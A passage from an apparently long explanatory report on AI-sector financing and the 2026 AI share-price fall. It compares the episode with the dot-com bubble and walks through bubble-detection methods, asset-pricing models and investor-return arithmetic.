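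Suppliers also provide money. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory and the laboratory spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and, at a gross margin of 75%, $7.5 billion of gross profit, although no user of AI has paid anything yet. This can be a sensible way to help a good customer grow, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future orders. IT之家 reports that Oracle plans to use supplier financing and customers' advance payments to reduce its upfront spending on projects.

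The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. As EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains, that total covers existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans rather than losses. It overlaps heavily with the $3 trillion in commitments. The Bank found that the turmoil in AI shares had so far had little effect on other markets and that the British financial system had remained resilient.

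Other companies' finances can depend heavily on a single AI laboratory. Frey writes that by November 2025 OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to future computing capacity, about a hundred times its revenue that year. He cites a warning from the credit-rating firm Moody's that a meaningful share of Oracle's data-centre growth depended on OpenAI. Oracle still has to pay its own lenders if OpenAI earns less than planned.

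### How late revenue becomes default

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said late profits are one way AI investment could threaten financial stability (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). Late profits are especially dangerous for borrowers who plan to refinance, or repay an old loan with a new one.

Suppose a data-centre company borrows $8 billion for five years at 8%. It pays $640 million of interest a year and owes the full $8 billion at the end. By then it expects to earn $1.4 billion a year before interest, and lenders will provide up to six times yearly earnings. The company would then be able to borrow up to $8.4 billion, which is enough to repay the old loan.

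But customers arrive two years later than planned, and in year five the company earns only $900 million. It has paid its interest on time and has $260 million a year left over. But lenders will lend it only six times its earnings, or $5.4 billion, which is $2.6 billion less than it must repay, so it defaults. The company may still earn the forecast $1.4 billion in year seven, but the lenders or new owners will collect it. If lenders had agreed to a new $8 billion loan at 11%, interest would have taken $880 million of the $900 million.

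Amazon or Microsoft could fill a gap of $2.6 billion from its other businesses, but a small company that only rents out AI chips probably couldn't. OpenAI has no profits to draw on, but it has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to figures that Forlini reports. It could continue at that pace for almost three years. Its need for money could grow, though, and it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its asking valuation.

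A longer loan would have saved the company in the example, but long loans don't suit chips. Say a company borrows $10 billion for ten years at 8% to buy chips, and repays it in equal yearly instalments. After five years it still owes about $6 billion, but by then the chips may be worth very little. With a five-year loan, it would have to earn enough to repay everything within five years, or refinance. The Bank of England notes that most bond investors prefer loans longer than the life of a chip. So far, most long-term debt has paid for buildings, but JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may require more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

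Borrowing had become harder for some companies by autumn 2026. New AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Monthly totals vary widely because a few huge deals can dominate them, and the hyperscalers could still sell bonds. But lower-rated AI borrowers had to pay a larger premium over safe interest rates, EconoTimes reports, and safe rates were also high. In early December, traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate again that month, according to Xinhua.

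If a borrower defaults, lenders can take the data centre and look for a new tenant or buyer. The lenders to failed telecom companies recovered little, but whoever bought the fibre could wait for customers. Lenders who take over AI chips have to find customers quickly, before newer chips push rents down further. They may also be competing with other lenders selling the same kind of chip.

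## How well does the dot-com comparison fit AI?

The AI boom takes up more of the American economy and stock market than the dot-com boom did. But its biggest companies are much more profitable, and in autumn 2026 customers still wanted more computing power than data centres could supply.

| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 price relative to ten years' average earnings | 44 at the peak | 39.6 in late 2025 |
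| Value of the leading equipment maker | Cisco: about 200 times yearly profit | Nvidia: about 17 times yearly operating profit |
| Value of young companies | Online retailers: 16 times yearly sales | OpenAI: 25 times yearly sales |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 18% | 30% |
| Technology's share of the S&P 500 | About a third | About 40% |
| New listings | About 480 in 1999, raising $65 billion in total | Anthropic alone raised $94 billion |
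| Main source of money | Share sales and borrowing | Large companies' profits, with more and more borrowing |
| Use of new capacity | Most fibre still dark four years after the crash | Demand above supply in October 2026 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.8% a year, 1995 to 2004 | 2.2% a year since mid-2022 |

### Prices and profits

In *AI's bubble watch*, Shah assesses the market as a whole using the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. By this measure, American shares were about a tenth cheaper in late 2025 than at the dot-com peak. The long average smooths out recessions, but it makes shares look expensive when profits have recently jumped, as they have at the big technology companies.

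Nvidia is the obvious counterpart to Cisco, since both sold the equipment that other companies were rushing to install. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 47.5% of its market value, or more than $2.5 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November 2026, which means it had been worth about $5.3 trillion. Its operating profit was running at $310 billion a year, so its market value fell from about 17 times profit at the peak to about 9 times. Both multiples would be a little higher after tax, but still far below Cisco's 200.

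A price of nine times profit usually means investors doubt the profit will last. If Nvidia's sales fell by half and its operating margin dropped from 67% to 50%, its yearly operating profit would be about $116 billion, and its peak price would have been 45 times that. Cisco's shareholders paid too much for growth that took 25 years to arrive, whereas the risk for Nvidia's shareholders is that today's profit depends on a building boom that may not continue.

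OpenAI looks much more like a dot-com company. In November it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, while the 50 online retailers that Ofek and Richardson studied were worth 16 times their sales. Those retailers lost 80 cents for every dollar of sales, and OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter was $1.09 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI is far bigger than any of them was and its revenue has grown very quickly, but an investor who buys at that price needs years of further growth and, eventually, a large profit margin.

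### Money and new listings

Hundreds of small companies listed in 1999, and their shares rose by about 70% on average on the first day. AI has produced a few very large listings. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), and the total reached about $94 billion by the time the sale closed. After inflation, that is roughly 70% of what all American listings raised in 1999.

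Economists treat share sales as a warning sign because owners have the most reason to sell when they think the price is high. This sign was largely missing until 2026 because the leading AI laboratories had raised their money privately. It appeared in the months before the market fell. In June, Fortune was already reporting a debate on Wall Street about whether a "flood of mega-IPOs" signalled a downturn.

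According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, a key difference from the dot-com era is that rich, established companies are paying for so much of the AI boom. It adds that the money has mostly bought infrastructure that owners can put to other uses, while internet companies spent heavily on marketing. Pets.com did spend heavily on marketing, but the telecom companies of the 1990s bought infrastructure too, and they lost far more money than the online shops did. Chips can move from one customer to another, but they age much faster than fibre-optic cable.

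The difference in funding is also shrinking. 虎嗅网 estimates that companies have sold more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds, over twice the Bank of England's figure, which covers only the largest spenders. It also finds that AI companies received 82.7% of American venture capital in 2026, and that investment in computers and software has reached 5.37% of GDP, above its 2000 peak.

Stock market concentration affects people who never chose to bet on AI. In late 2025 the five largest companies made up 30% of the S&P 500, the highest share in 50 years by Shah's account, and technology made up about 40%, according to AP's *Is there an AI bubble?*. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $30,000 in five companies, compared with about $18,000 in March 2000. European savers are also exposed, because euro-area investment funds have bought many more AI shares and bonds in recent years.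 Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned about this on 16 November, as reported in The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026).

### Productivity and demand

Frey thinks the dot-com comparison is too favorable to AI, because the internet's gains were visible in national productivity figures while its bubble was still growing, and AI's are much less visible. The figures since he made this argument mostly support him, especially the near-zero growth in total factor productivity over the past year.

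But in his comparison, Frey credits the internet with gains that came mostly from other sources. The internet probably contributed a few tenths of a percentage point a year before 2000. The rough estimate for AI, a total gain of 0.3% since 2024, is smaller, but the gap is much narrower than in the national figures.

The usual reply to Frey is that customers already want AI. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres already in service. Gildea studied about 200 earlier construction-heavy booms, and three quarters of them ended in a bust, typically because companies had built capacity before customers were paying for it, which AI companies have so far not done.

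The 143% is good evidence that people are using the data centres, but the revenue includes what AI laboratories pay for computing, partly with investors' money. The estimate also leaves out data centres still under construction, and Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover those due in the next two years. Telecom companies could also have pointed to busy networks in 1998, before most of the unused fibre was laid.

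### The fall of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, while the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. The Nasdaq fell faster in 2000, when it lost 34% in the five weeks after its March peak.

Anthropic's listing came near the end of this stretch. The shares were offered at $83, climbed to $115.10 shortly after trading began on 19 November, and closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below that peak. Many investors had hoped that a successful listing would revive AI shares. Nvidia had also just reported strong results and raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell 14% on Anthropic's first full day of trading.

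Prices were still falling two weeks later. On 4 December the Nasdaq dropped 2.36% to 24,187 and the S&P 500 dropped 1.47% to 7,297, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, reached their lowest price in more than three years. But even after a sharp fall on 2 December, chip shares as a group were still up about 36% for the year. The Nasdaq, by contrast, fell 39% in 2000.

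Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared seven technology companies that went through both episodes. He measured each share's fall from its high to the end of 2000, and from its high to late November 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
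| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |
| Average | −52% | −51% |

The averages are almost identical, but all seven companies survived the dot-com crash. A list that included Pets.com and Global Crossing would look much worse for 2000. Most of the seven are also chip and equipment makers, so the list is weak evidence about Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

The dot-com crash was also far from over at the end of 2000. The Nasdaq had lost about half its value by then and went on to lose more than half of what was left. Nvidia's shares more than recovered in 2001, but then lost about 90% in 2002. Investors therefore can't tell from a fall of 50% or 60% whether the worst is over.

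Mackintosh thinks the main difference so far is that the dot-com bust led to a recession, which dragged down other companies and set off another deep fall in 2001. In both episodes investors moved money into safer industries. Utilities and makers of household goods rose more than 40% in 2000, and health shares rose 24% between late April and late November 2026. One worrying sign came in early December, when figures showed that the US had unexpectedly lost jobs in November, though unemployment also fell, to 4%.

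Professional investors disagreed about what the fall meant. Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs told Bomey that the market was "selling first and asking questions later", which suggests he thought the fall was at least partly an overreaction. The economist Owen Lamont had argued that AI shares were not in a bubble, but by late November he put the probability of a bubble in American shares at 70%, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026).

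### Why did prices fall?

Several things went wrong at once, and some had little to do with whether AI is useful. Interest rates were rising, for example. A simple formula for the value of a share whose payments grow steadily shows how much that can matter:

value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If a share's payments grow by 5% a year and investors require a 10% return, the share is worth 20 times next year's payment. If they require 11%, it is worth 16.7 times, a fall of 17%. A rise of about one percentage point in the required return could therefore explain the whole fall in the Nasdaq. To explain Nvidia's fall, the required return would have to rise by 4.5 percentage points, to 14.5%, and interest rates moved by far less than that.

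In *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October, a week after Nvidia's peak, the investor Ruchir Sharma had predicted that interest rates would cause trouble. He argued that the US government's deficit, above 6% of GDP, was supporting more than half of companies' profits, because money the government spends without taxing it back becomes somebody's income. If bond investors demanded higher rates to finance such deficits, long-term rates would rise and AI companies would struggle to pay for their expansion. Credit tightened that autumn, so his account fits part of what happened.

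Politics hurt too. In the November midterm elections, voters overwhelmingly backed pauses on building data centres. Taiwan's stock index, which chip makers dominate, then had its largest one-day fall on record in points, though such records are easier to set when an index is high. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026) links the fall to uncertainty over American data-centre policy. A pause would hurt chip sellers but could help companies that already own data centres, because computing power would stay scarce. Members of both American parties were also calling for tighter limits on chip exports, which would reduce sales at Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices.

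Nvidia also had its own problems, including a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. Two weeks later, it was reported that the company would probably file its quarterly accounts late. If Nvidia's shares had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, the company would have been worth about $4.3 trillion on 20 November instead of $2.8 trillion.

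Nvidia's scandals don't explain that whole gap, though. Micron, Seagate and Oracle had no such scandal and had fallen even further from their highs, so investors were evidently marking down many companies that depend on AI spending. The clearest bad news about AI itself, the report on 4 December that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, came after most of the fall. Prices alone can't show how much investors had changed their minds about AI's long-term profits.

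### Testing for a bubble

Researchers have used statistical methods to look for an AI bubble, and their conclusions range from almost certainly a bubble to perhaps none at all. The most quoted figure comes from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, who estimated a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. London Business School's article *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) advises business leaders to prepare for a crash.

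The study measures how worried financial journalists sound. The economists used language models to sort through about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* and found 468,000 with substantial discussion of financial markets (Wilkins, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, 2026). They scored each one for signs of speculation and combined the scores into an index. They compared the index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s (Techkoll, *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent*, 2026). The archive runs from 1843 to 2013, so they had to extend the index to reach 2026.

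Journalists warn of crashes far too often. 中财网 reports that their articles have on average implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, when the true frequency was 5.7%. The economists therefore look for times when the warnings are unusually strong. One of them, Marco Grotteria, said the press "cries wolf all the time", but that its warnings were now stronger than usual.

The 97% comes from only one of the study's three statistical models, and the other two gave about 40%. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash.

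A short calculation suggests that 40% is easier to believe than 97%. If markets are in a bubble a fifth of the time, evidence has to be about 130 times as common during bubbles as at other times to raise the probability of a bubble from 20% to 97%. To raise it to 40%, the evidence only has to be 2.7 times as common. A 130-fold difference is very hard to establish from 22 bubbles. The index also predicts returns only modestly well, reducing errors in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the following year by 11%.

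Evidence also suggests that loud warnings come too early to help much with timing. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes a study of media coverage of shares that boomed and then collapsed. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo grew about a year before its shares peaked, and the proportion of articles calling it a bubble had halved by the time they crashed. Evidence Investor calls widespread warnings "paradoxically reassuring" for this reason. American Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025, eleven months before Nvidia's shares did. People who sold AI shares because of those warnings sold early, much like people who sold Yahoo in 1998.

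### Tests based on prices

Other tests use prices instead of press coverage. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) says that his investment firm, GMO, counts any inflation-adjusted price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend as a bubble. If prices were normally distributed around the trend, they would be that high about 2% of the time. GMO has found more than 300 such cases, and by January 2026 the US stock market had met this definition for a long time. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't account for profits, so it would give the same result whether Nvidia's profits had risen twentyfold or not at all. Grantham acknowledges a few cases in which the world really had changed, such as oil after 1970.

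In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) explain several more elaborate methods and what each can and can't detect, though they don't run the tests themselves.

One method estimates fundamental value and compares it with the price:

excess = log(price) − log(estimated fundamental value)

Whether a share looks overpriced depends heavily on how fast its payments are expected to grow. Suppose a share costs $200 and will pay $10 next year, and investors require a 10% annual return. If its payments grow by 6% a year, the formula given earlier values it at $250, so it is underpriced. If they grow by 4%, it is worth $167, so it is overpriced by a fifth. Few people could say with confidence which growth rate is right for an AI company.

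A second method, known as an explosive-root test, avoids estimating value. In an ordinary market, a high price doesn't make the next rise any larger. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster. The test uses a regression, of which this is the core:

change in price = constant + β × previous price

A β reliably above zero means that the price tends to gain more as it rises. For instance, a share might gain $2 a month when it costs $100 and $4 a month when it costs $200. The test can estimate when this pattern began, and economists have used it on the Nasdaq of the 1990s. But a company's sales can also grow explosively. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, so its share price could produce a β above zero without any bubble. Applying the test to the ratio of price to sales reduces this problem.

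A third method looks for prices whose growth keeps speeding up and estimates when that growth must end. If a price takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, it would have to double infinitely many times before month 24. The pattern must therefore break by then, though it may end in a slow decline instead of a crash. The full formula adds price swings that get faster as that date approaches. Its seven adjustable numbers let it fit many price histories that were never bubbles, and small changes in the starting date can move the predicted end a long way.

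These methods disagree partly because they define a bubble differently. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey, notes that economic historians often define bubbles by example, listing tulips, the dot-coms and so on. The London and Cambridge study does much the same, since it compares the tone of the press with its tone in 22 episodes that people already call bubbles. Grantham looks at whether prices are unusually high, and the explosive-root test checks whether they are accelerating. Either can easily happen without the other. After the fall of autumn 2026, for example, prices could still be high by Grantham's rule but were certainly not accelerating.

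Another difficulty with methods that borrow patterns from the dot-com era is that the AI era may not look like it. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) tested whether networks of scientific citations could warn of an AI bubble. The AI-era networks were completely different from those of the 1990s. The researchers concluded from data on share prices and new listings that AI was either a new form of bubble or not a bubble.

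Wang and Chen argued in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it. They were most worried about privately held AI laboratories, software companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the leading chip makers had much better support from actual revenue and profit. This distinction is sensible, but it would not have protected investors that autumn. Nvidia had some of the strongest profits in the world and still lost nearly half its value. The laboratories may have fallen as far, but most of their shares don't trade publicly, so nobody can observe a daily price.

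### A fall without a bubble

Viola (2026) argues in *The AI boom*, published by the ECB in August 2026, before the fall, that share prices can also drop sharply without a bubble. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, summarises Viola's two explanations for high AI share prices. In the first, overconfident investors have pushed prices too high and will eventually be disappointed. In the second, investors are sensible. They pay a lot for AI shares because the technology might transform the economy, and while only a few companies depend on it, they can spread the risk by owning other assets.

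As AI spreads, that protection disappears. Once banks, factories and hospitals all depend on AI, a failure would hurt most of an investor's other shares at the same time, and she might lose her job too. Investors then demand a higher return for holding AI shares. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and its payments grow by 5% a year. If the required return rises from 9% to 11%, the share's price falls by a third, from $125 to $83, even though the expected payments haven't changed.

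Under this second explanation, AI shares could fall because the technology is succeeding. An investor who correctly predicts that AI will spread through the economy by 2030 might still lose money before then. This explanation probably doesn't account for much of the fall in autumn 2026, which was too quick to match the gradual spread of AI and followed a run of bad news.

The ECB economists also warn that governments have less room to soften a crash than they did after the dot-com boom. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. In December 2026, investors expected the Fed to raise rates, even though AI shares were already well below their highs.

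## When do early investors lose, and when do they win?

The idea that AI shares could fall because AI is succeeding comes from an attempt to explain the dot-com crash. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi asked whether sensible investors could produce what looks like a bubble. Their paper won a major finance prize in 2025, and Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied its argument to AI.

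### Why shares can fall when a technology succeeds

The model starts with a new technology whose effect on productivity nobody knows. A few new companies try it on a small scale. Other businesses wait to see the results, because switching is costly and they can't switch back.

At this stage, uncertainty raises the price of the new companies' shares, because a very good outcome would multiply profits many times, while shareholders can't lose more than they paid. Investors also demand little extra return for the risk, because the new companies are only a tiny part of their wealth.

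Good results then raise expected profits, which pushes prices up. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. As in Viola's account of AI, investors then require a higher return, which pushes prices down.

Suppose a share is expected to pay $4 next year, its payments grow by 4% a year, and investors require an 8% return. The share is worth $100. Good results raise next year's expected payment to $5, and the price rises to $125. If wide adoption then raises the required return to 11%, the price falls to $71. Anyone who bought at $125 has lost 43%, even though the expected payment is still a quarter higher than it was at first.

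The model also gives the size of this effect at the moment when businesses decide:

price if they adopt ÷ price if they don't = e^(−risk aversion × A² × σ²)

Here σ is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, and A roughly reflects how many years the technology has left to affect people's wealth. In Pástor and Veronesi's main example, risk aversion is 4, A is about 18 and σ is about 0.035, so the ratio is about 0.2. This means that if a technology barely passes the test for adoption, shares in its companies are worth about a fifth of what they would be worth if it had barely failed.

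Investors in the model can't profit from knowing about this rise and fall in stock prices, because only about 2% of new technologies win wide adoption and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories and found that, across all of them, investors earned the return they required. The rise and fall appears on average only in the histories where the technology succeeded, which are the ones people later study. It is strongest when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast, which could well describe AI.

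### The evidence from the internet and American railways

If the model is right, shares in a new technology should move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. The usual measure is beta. Shares with a beta of 2 tend to move by 2% when other shares move by 1%. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. National TFP growth then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, so Pástor and Veronesi conclude that businesses had adopted the internet on a large scale by 2002.

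They found a similar pattern in American railways, which grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860. The beta of railway shares rose from roughly 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58.3% and other shares by 33.9%, although railways were about to dominate American transport.

The railway evidence is thin. Few railways had regularly recorded share prices before 1848, and several banks failed in 1857, which would have hurt shares anyway. Pástor and Veronesi also date the adoption of both technologies partly by when beta peaked, so the match between model and data is less impressive than it looks. A study they cite offers a more direct test, following 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites. Those that launched before March 2000 mostly took on company-specific risk, while later adopters took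 on more market-wide risk.

Over-optimism is a simpler explanation for dot-com prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) point out in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* that the growth Ofek and Richardson found priced into the stocks would have been extraordinary even if investors had required no return for decades. No change in the required return can make such prices reasonable. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may have played a part, and that their model can't explain why companies laid so much unused fibre. But they argue that over-optimism alone doesn't explain why beta would rise.

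Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a more damaging problem in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. The bubble in Pástor and Veronesi's main example depends on businesses being able to adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the whole increase in risk lowers prices at once. If businesses can adopt whenever they like, the same news only brings adoption somewhat closer. With the numbers above, and 21 years left in the model, bringing adoption forward by one year lowers the price by about 7% by itself. Expected profits rise by enough to outweigh that fall, so prices climb steadily and no bubble appears.

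Gutierrez and Ready also point out that the model requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. Dot-com profits and prices fell together. At AI companies, profits and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. The fall in Nvidia's share price in autumn 2026 looks more like the model, since the company's revenue had doubled in a year and was still rising. But investors may simply have expected its future profits to be lower, which current profits can't rule out. The model is best treated as proof that a falling price doesn't show a technology has failed, but it is a doubtful explanation of any particular crash.

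### Does there have to be a crash?

The economist Carlota Perez treats a crash as a normal stage in a technology's history. Wang and Chen use her framework to compare AI with earlier booms. In the first phase, "installation", speculators pay for infrastructure long before it can be profitable. A crash ends the speculation. In the next phase, "deployment", ordinary businesses learn to use what the speculators built, and most of the productivity gains arrive.

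The fibre-optic networks of the 1990s fit this sequence well, with the good returns going to people who bought them cheaply after the crash.

Other cases fit this pattern badly. American factories made their largest gains from electric motors in the ten years before the crash of 1929, and productivity growth had sped up five years before the Nasdaq peaked. Lasers and polyester spread without a boom and bust. Nearly half of the industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues counted did not crash within two years. A crash can also slow a technology down, as it did electric light in London after 1882.

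A crash makes infrastructure cheaper, but ordinary competition can too, as falling computer prices showed in the 1990s. Crashes seem to depend more on how people pay for a technology than on what the technology requires. An investor who stays out until a crash may therefore wait a long time and miss large gains.

### Why informed investors don't end a bubble

Professional investors who think share prices are too high could sell until prices fall. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a paper unrelated to the book of that name, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain why these investors may prefer to keep their shares.

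In their model, good news about a technology raises share prices, and overexcited buyers keep driving them up after they exceed what the shares are worth. Professional investors notice this one after another, but none knows how many others noticed earlier. The price falls only once enough of them have sold. An investor who sells alone doesn't move the price and misses the gains that follow.

Suppose the shares rise by 4% a month and a crash would cut their price by 40%. If p is the chance of a crash in the next month, holding on is worthwhile as long as:

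(1 − p) × 4% > p × 40%

This is true whenever p is below about 9%. So a fund manager who is certain the shares are overpriced can still have good reason to own them for another month. But the professionals can't all sell before the crash, because their own selling causes it.

News can set off the crash by giving everyone the same moment to sell, even if it contains little information. An initial drop in price can do the same. This might be one reason a report about OpenAI's revenue moved so many other companies' shares on 4 December 2026, though the report was also bad news for OpenAI's suppliers.

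Brunnermeier and Nagel studied the investments of 53 managers of hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions) during the dot-com boom. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these managers had 31% of their share holdings in highly priced technology companies, which made up only 21% of the market. Their funds' returns also rose and fell with technology shares, so they weren't betting against those companies elsewhere.

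They also timed their sales well. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company three months before the quarter in which its shares peaked, 0.40% at the end of that quarter, and less afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter beat similar shares by about 4.5% over the next three months. The study covers only twelve quarters, so some of this could be luck, but the managers did no better than average with other kinds of shares.

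Griffin, Harris and colleagues found that institutions sold technology shares heavily after March 2000, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought them faster than before. Professionals can profit from a bubble if they sell early enough, but ordinary savers are more likely to be buying when the professionals sell.

Even professionals found the timing hard. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran a large fund for George Soros, thought technology stocks were overpriced but raised their share of the fund in mid-1999. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, meaning that the boom had ended sooner than expected.

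### What decides an investor's result

A shareholder's result depends on the company's value and on how many shares divide it. Leaving out dividends:

money back per dollar invested = (company's later value ÷ its value at purchase) × (old number of shares ÷ new number)

Early investors' returns depend partly on the price they pay. Cisco's buyers in 2000 paid too much, while Amazon's earliest shareholders were still ahead at the bottom of the crash.

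Borrowing can turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss. Suppose an investor buys $100,000 of shares with $50,000 of her own money and $50,000 borrowed from her broker. If the shares fall by half, they are worth only what she owes, and selling them to repay the loan leaves her with nothing. Someone who bought without borrowing could keep the shares and would be 50% ahead if they then tripled.

In practice she would probably have to act sooner. If her broker requires her stake to stay above a quarter of the shares' value, a fall of one third would force her to add money or sell. Someone who had bought Nvidia shares this way at their record in October 2026, and avoided a forced sale, would have had 5% of her own money left on 20 November.

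**New shares** can hurt investors even if the company survives. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, with 100 million shares at $100 each. The price falls to $20, and the company has to raise $1 billion to stay in business, so it sells 50 million new shares at $20. Some years later the company is worth $10 billion again, but it now has 150 million shares, each worth about $67. Investors who bought at $100 have still lost a third of their money. For the shares to get back to $100, the company would have to be worth $15 billion.

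If the company had raised the same $1 billion before the fall, it would have needed only 10 million new shares, and the share price would have recovered to $91. Companies that lose money are therefore safer investments if they raise plenty of cash while their shares are expensive. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in 2026. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could raise that by issuing 3.6% more shares. At a fifth of that valuation, it would have to issue 18% more, and do so again the next year if its losses continued.

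A pension saver who thinks shares are overpriced can wait for prices to fall, but a fund manager with the same opinion may lose clients first. Tiger Management, a large hedge fund, refused to buy overpriced technology shares in 1999. Its clients grew tired of missing the boom, and in the last quarter of that year they withdrew about 25% of the assets in one of its main funds, even though Tiger had doubled the notice they had to give. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Tiger announced that it was closing.

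When investors profit, and for how long, depends partly on where their company sits in the industry. Chip makers' shareholders can profit before AI raises productivity, but they suffer first if AI construction slows. Companies that use AI profit later, if at all. Pástor and Veronesi note that a new technology raises productivity permanently but profits only for a while. Selling at the right time therefore matters more to shareholders if rivals can copy everything their company has.

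### A few companies create most of the wealth

Owning many companies matters because a small number of them produce much of the stock market's gains. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder studied roughly 30,000 American shares from 1926 to 2025. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* reports that only 41.17% of them did better than short-term government debt. Together, the shares he studied created $91 trillion of wealth for shareholders, and half of that came from just 46 companies.

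The average share returned more than 30,000% over its life, while the median share lost 6.9%. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so an investor who misses them gets a return much closer to the median.

Suppose nine out of ten AI companies become worthless and the tenth rises thirtyfold in value. Someone who puts a tenth of her money into each triples her money. Someone who puts all her money into one company chosen at random has the same expected return, but a 90% chance of losing everything.

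Owning every company in a group doesn't help if the whole group is too expensive. If an investor puts equal amounts into ten companies, nine fail and the winner rises only fivefold, she loses half her money. That is roughly what happened to people who bought the entire Nasdaq in 2000. Investors may also be unable to buy the winner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that if a private company such as OpenAI develops the most valuable AI, the gain won't appear in a stock-market index.

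### Four ways AI could turn out

Suppose AI adds $2 trillion a year to output, about what the "substantial" scenario from Korinek and colleagues would reach after ten years if its pace continued. Suppose also that the gain arrives in either year 5 or year 15, and that AI companies keep either 20% or 5% of it as profit. Both shares are well above Nordhaus's 2.2%. Investors then value the companies at 20 times their yearly profit.

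A buyer pays $4 trillion for all of these companies today. That is roughly Nvidia's market value on 20 November 2026 plus the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

| Gain arrives | AI companies keep | Yearly profit | Worth today at 10% | Return on $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 20% | $400 billion | $5.0 trillion | 14.9% a year |
| Year 5 | 5% | $100 billion | $1.2 trillion | −12.9% a year |
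| Year 15 | 20% | $400 billion | $1.9 trillion | 4.7% a year |
| Year 15 | 5% | $100 billion | $0.5 trillion | −4.5% a year |

The example leaves out profits earned along the way, which are already large at Nvidia, and any money the companies still have to raise. With these numbers, the buyer loses half her money if the companies keep only 5% of the gain, whether the gain comes early or late. If the gain is merely delayed, she still makes a profit, but her return is poor.

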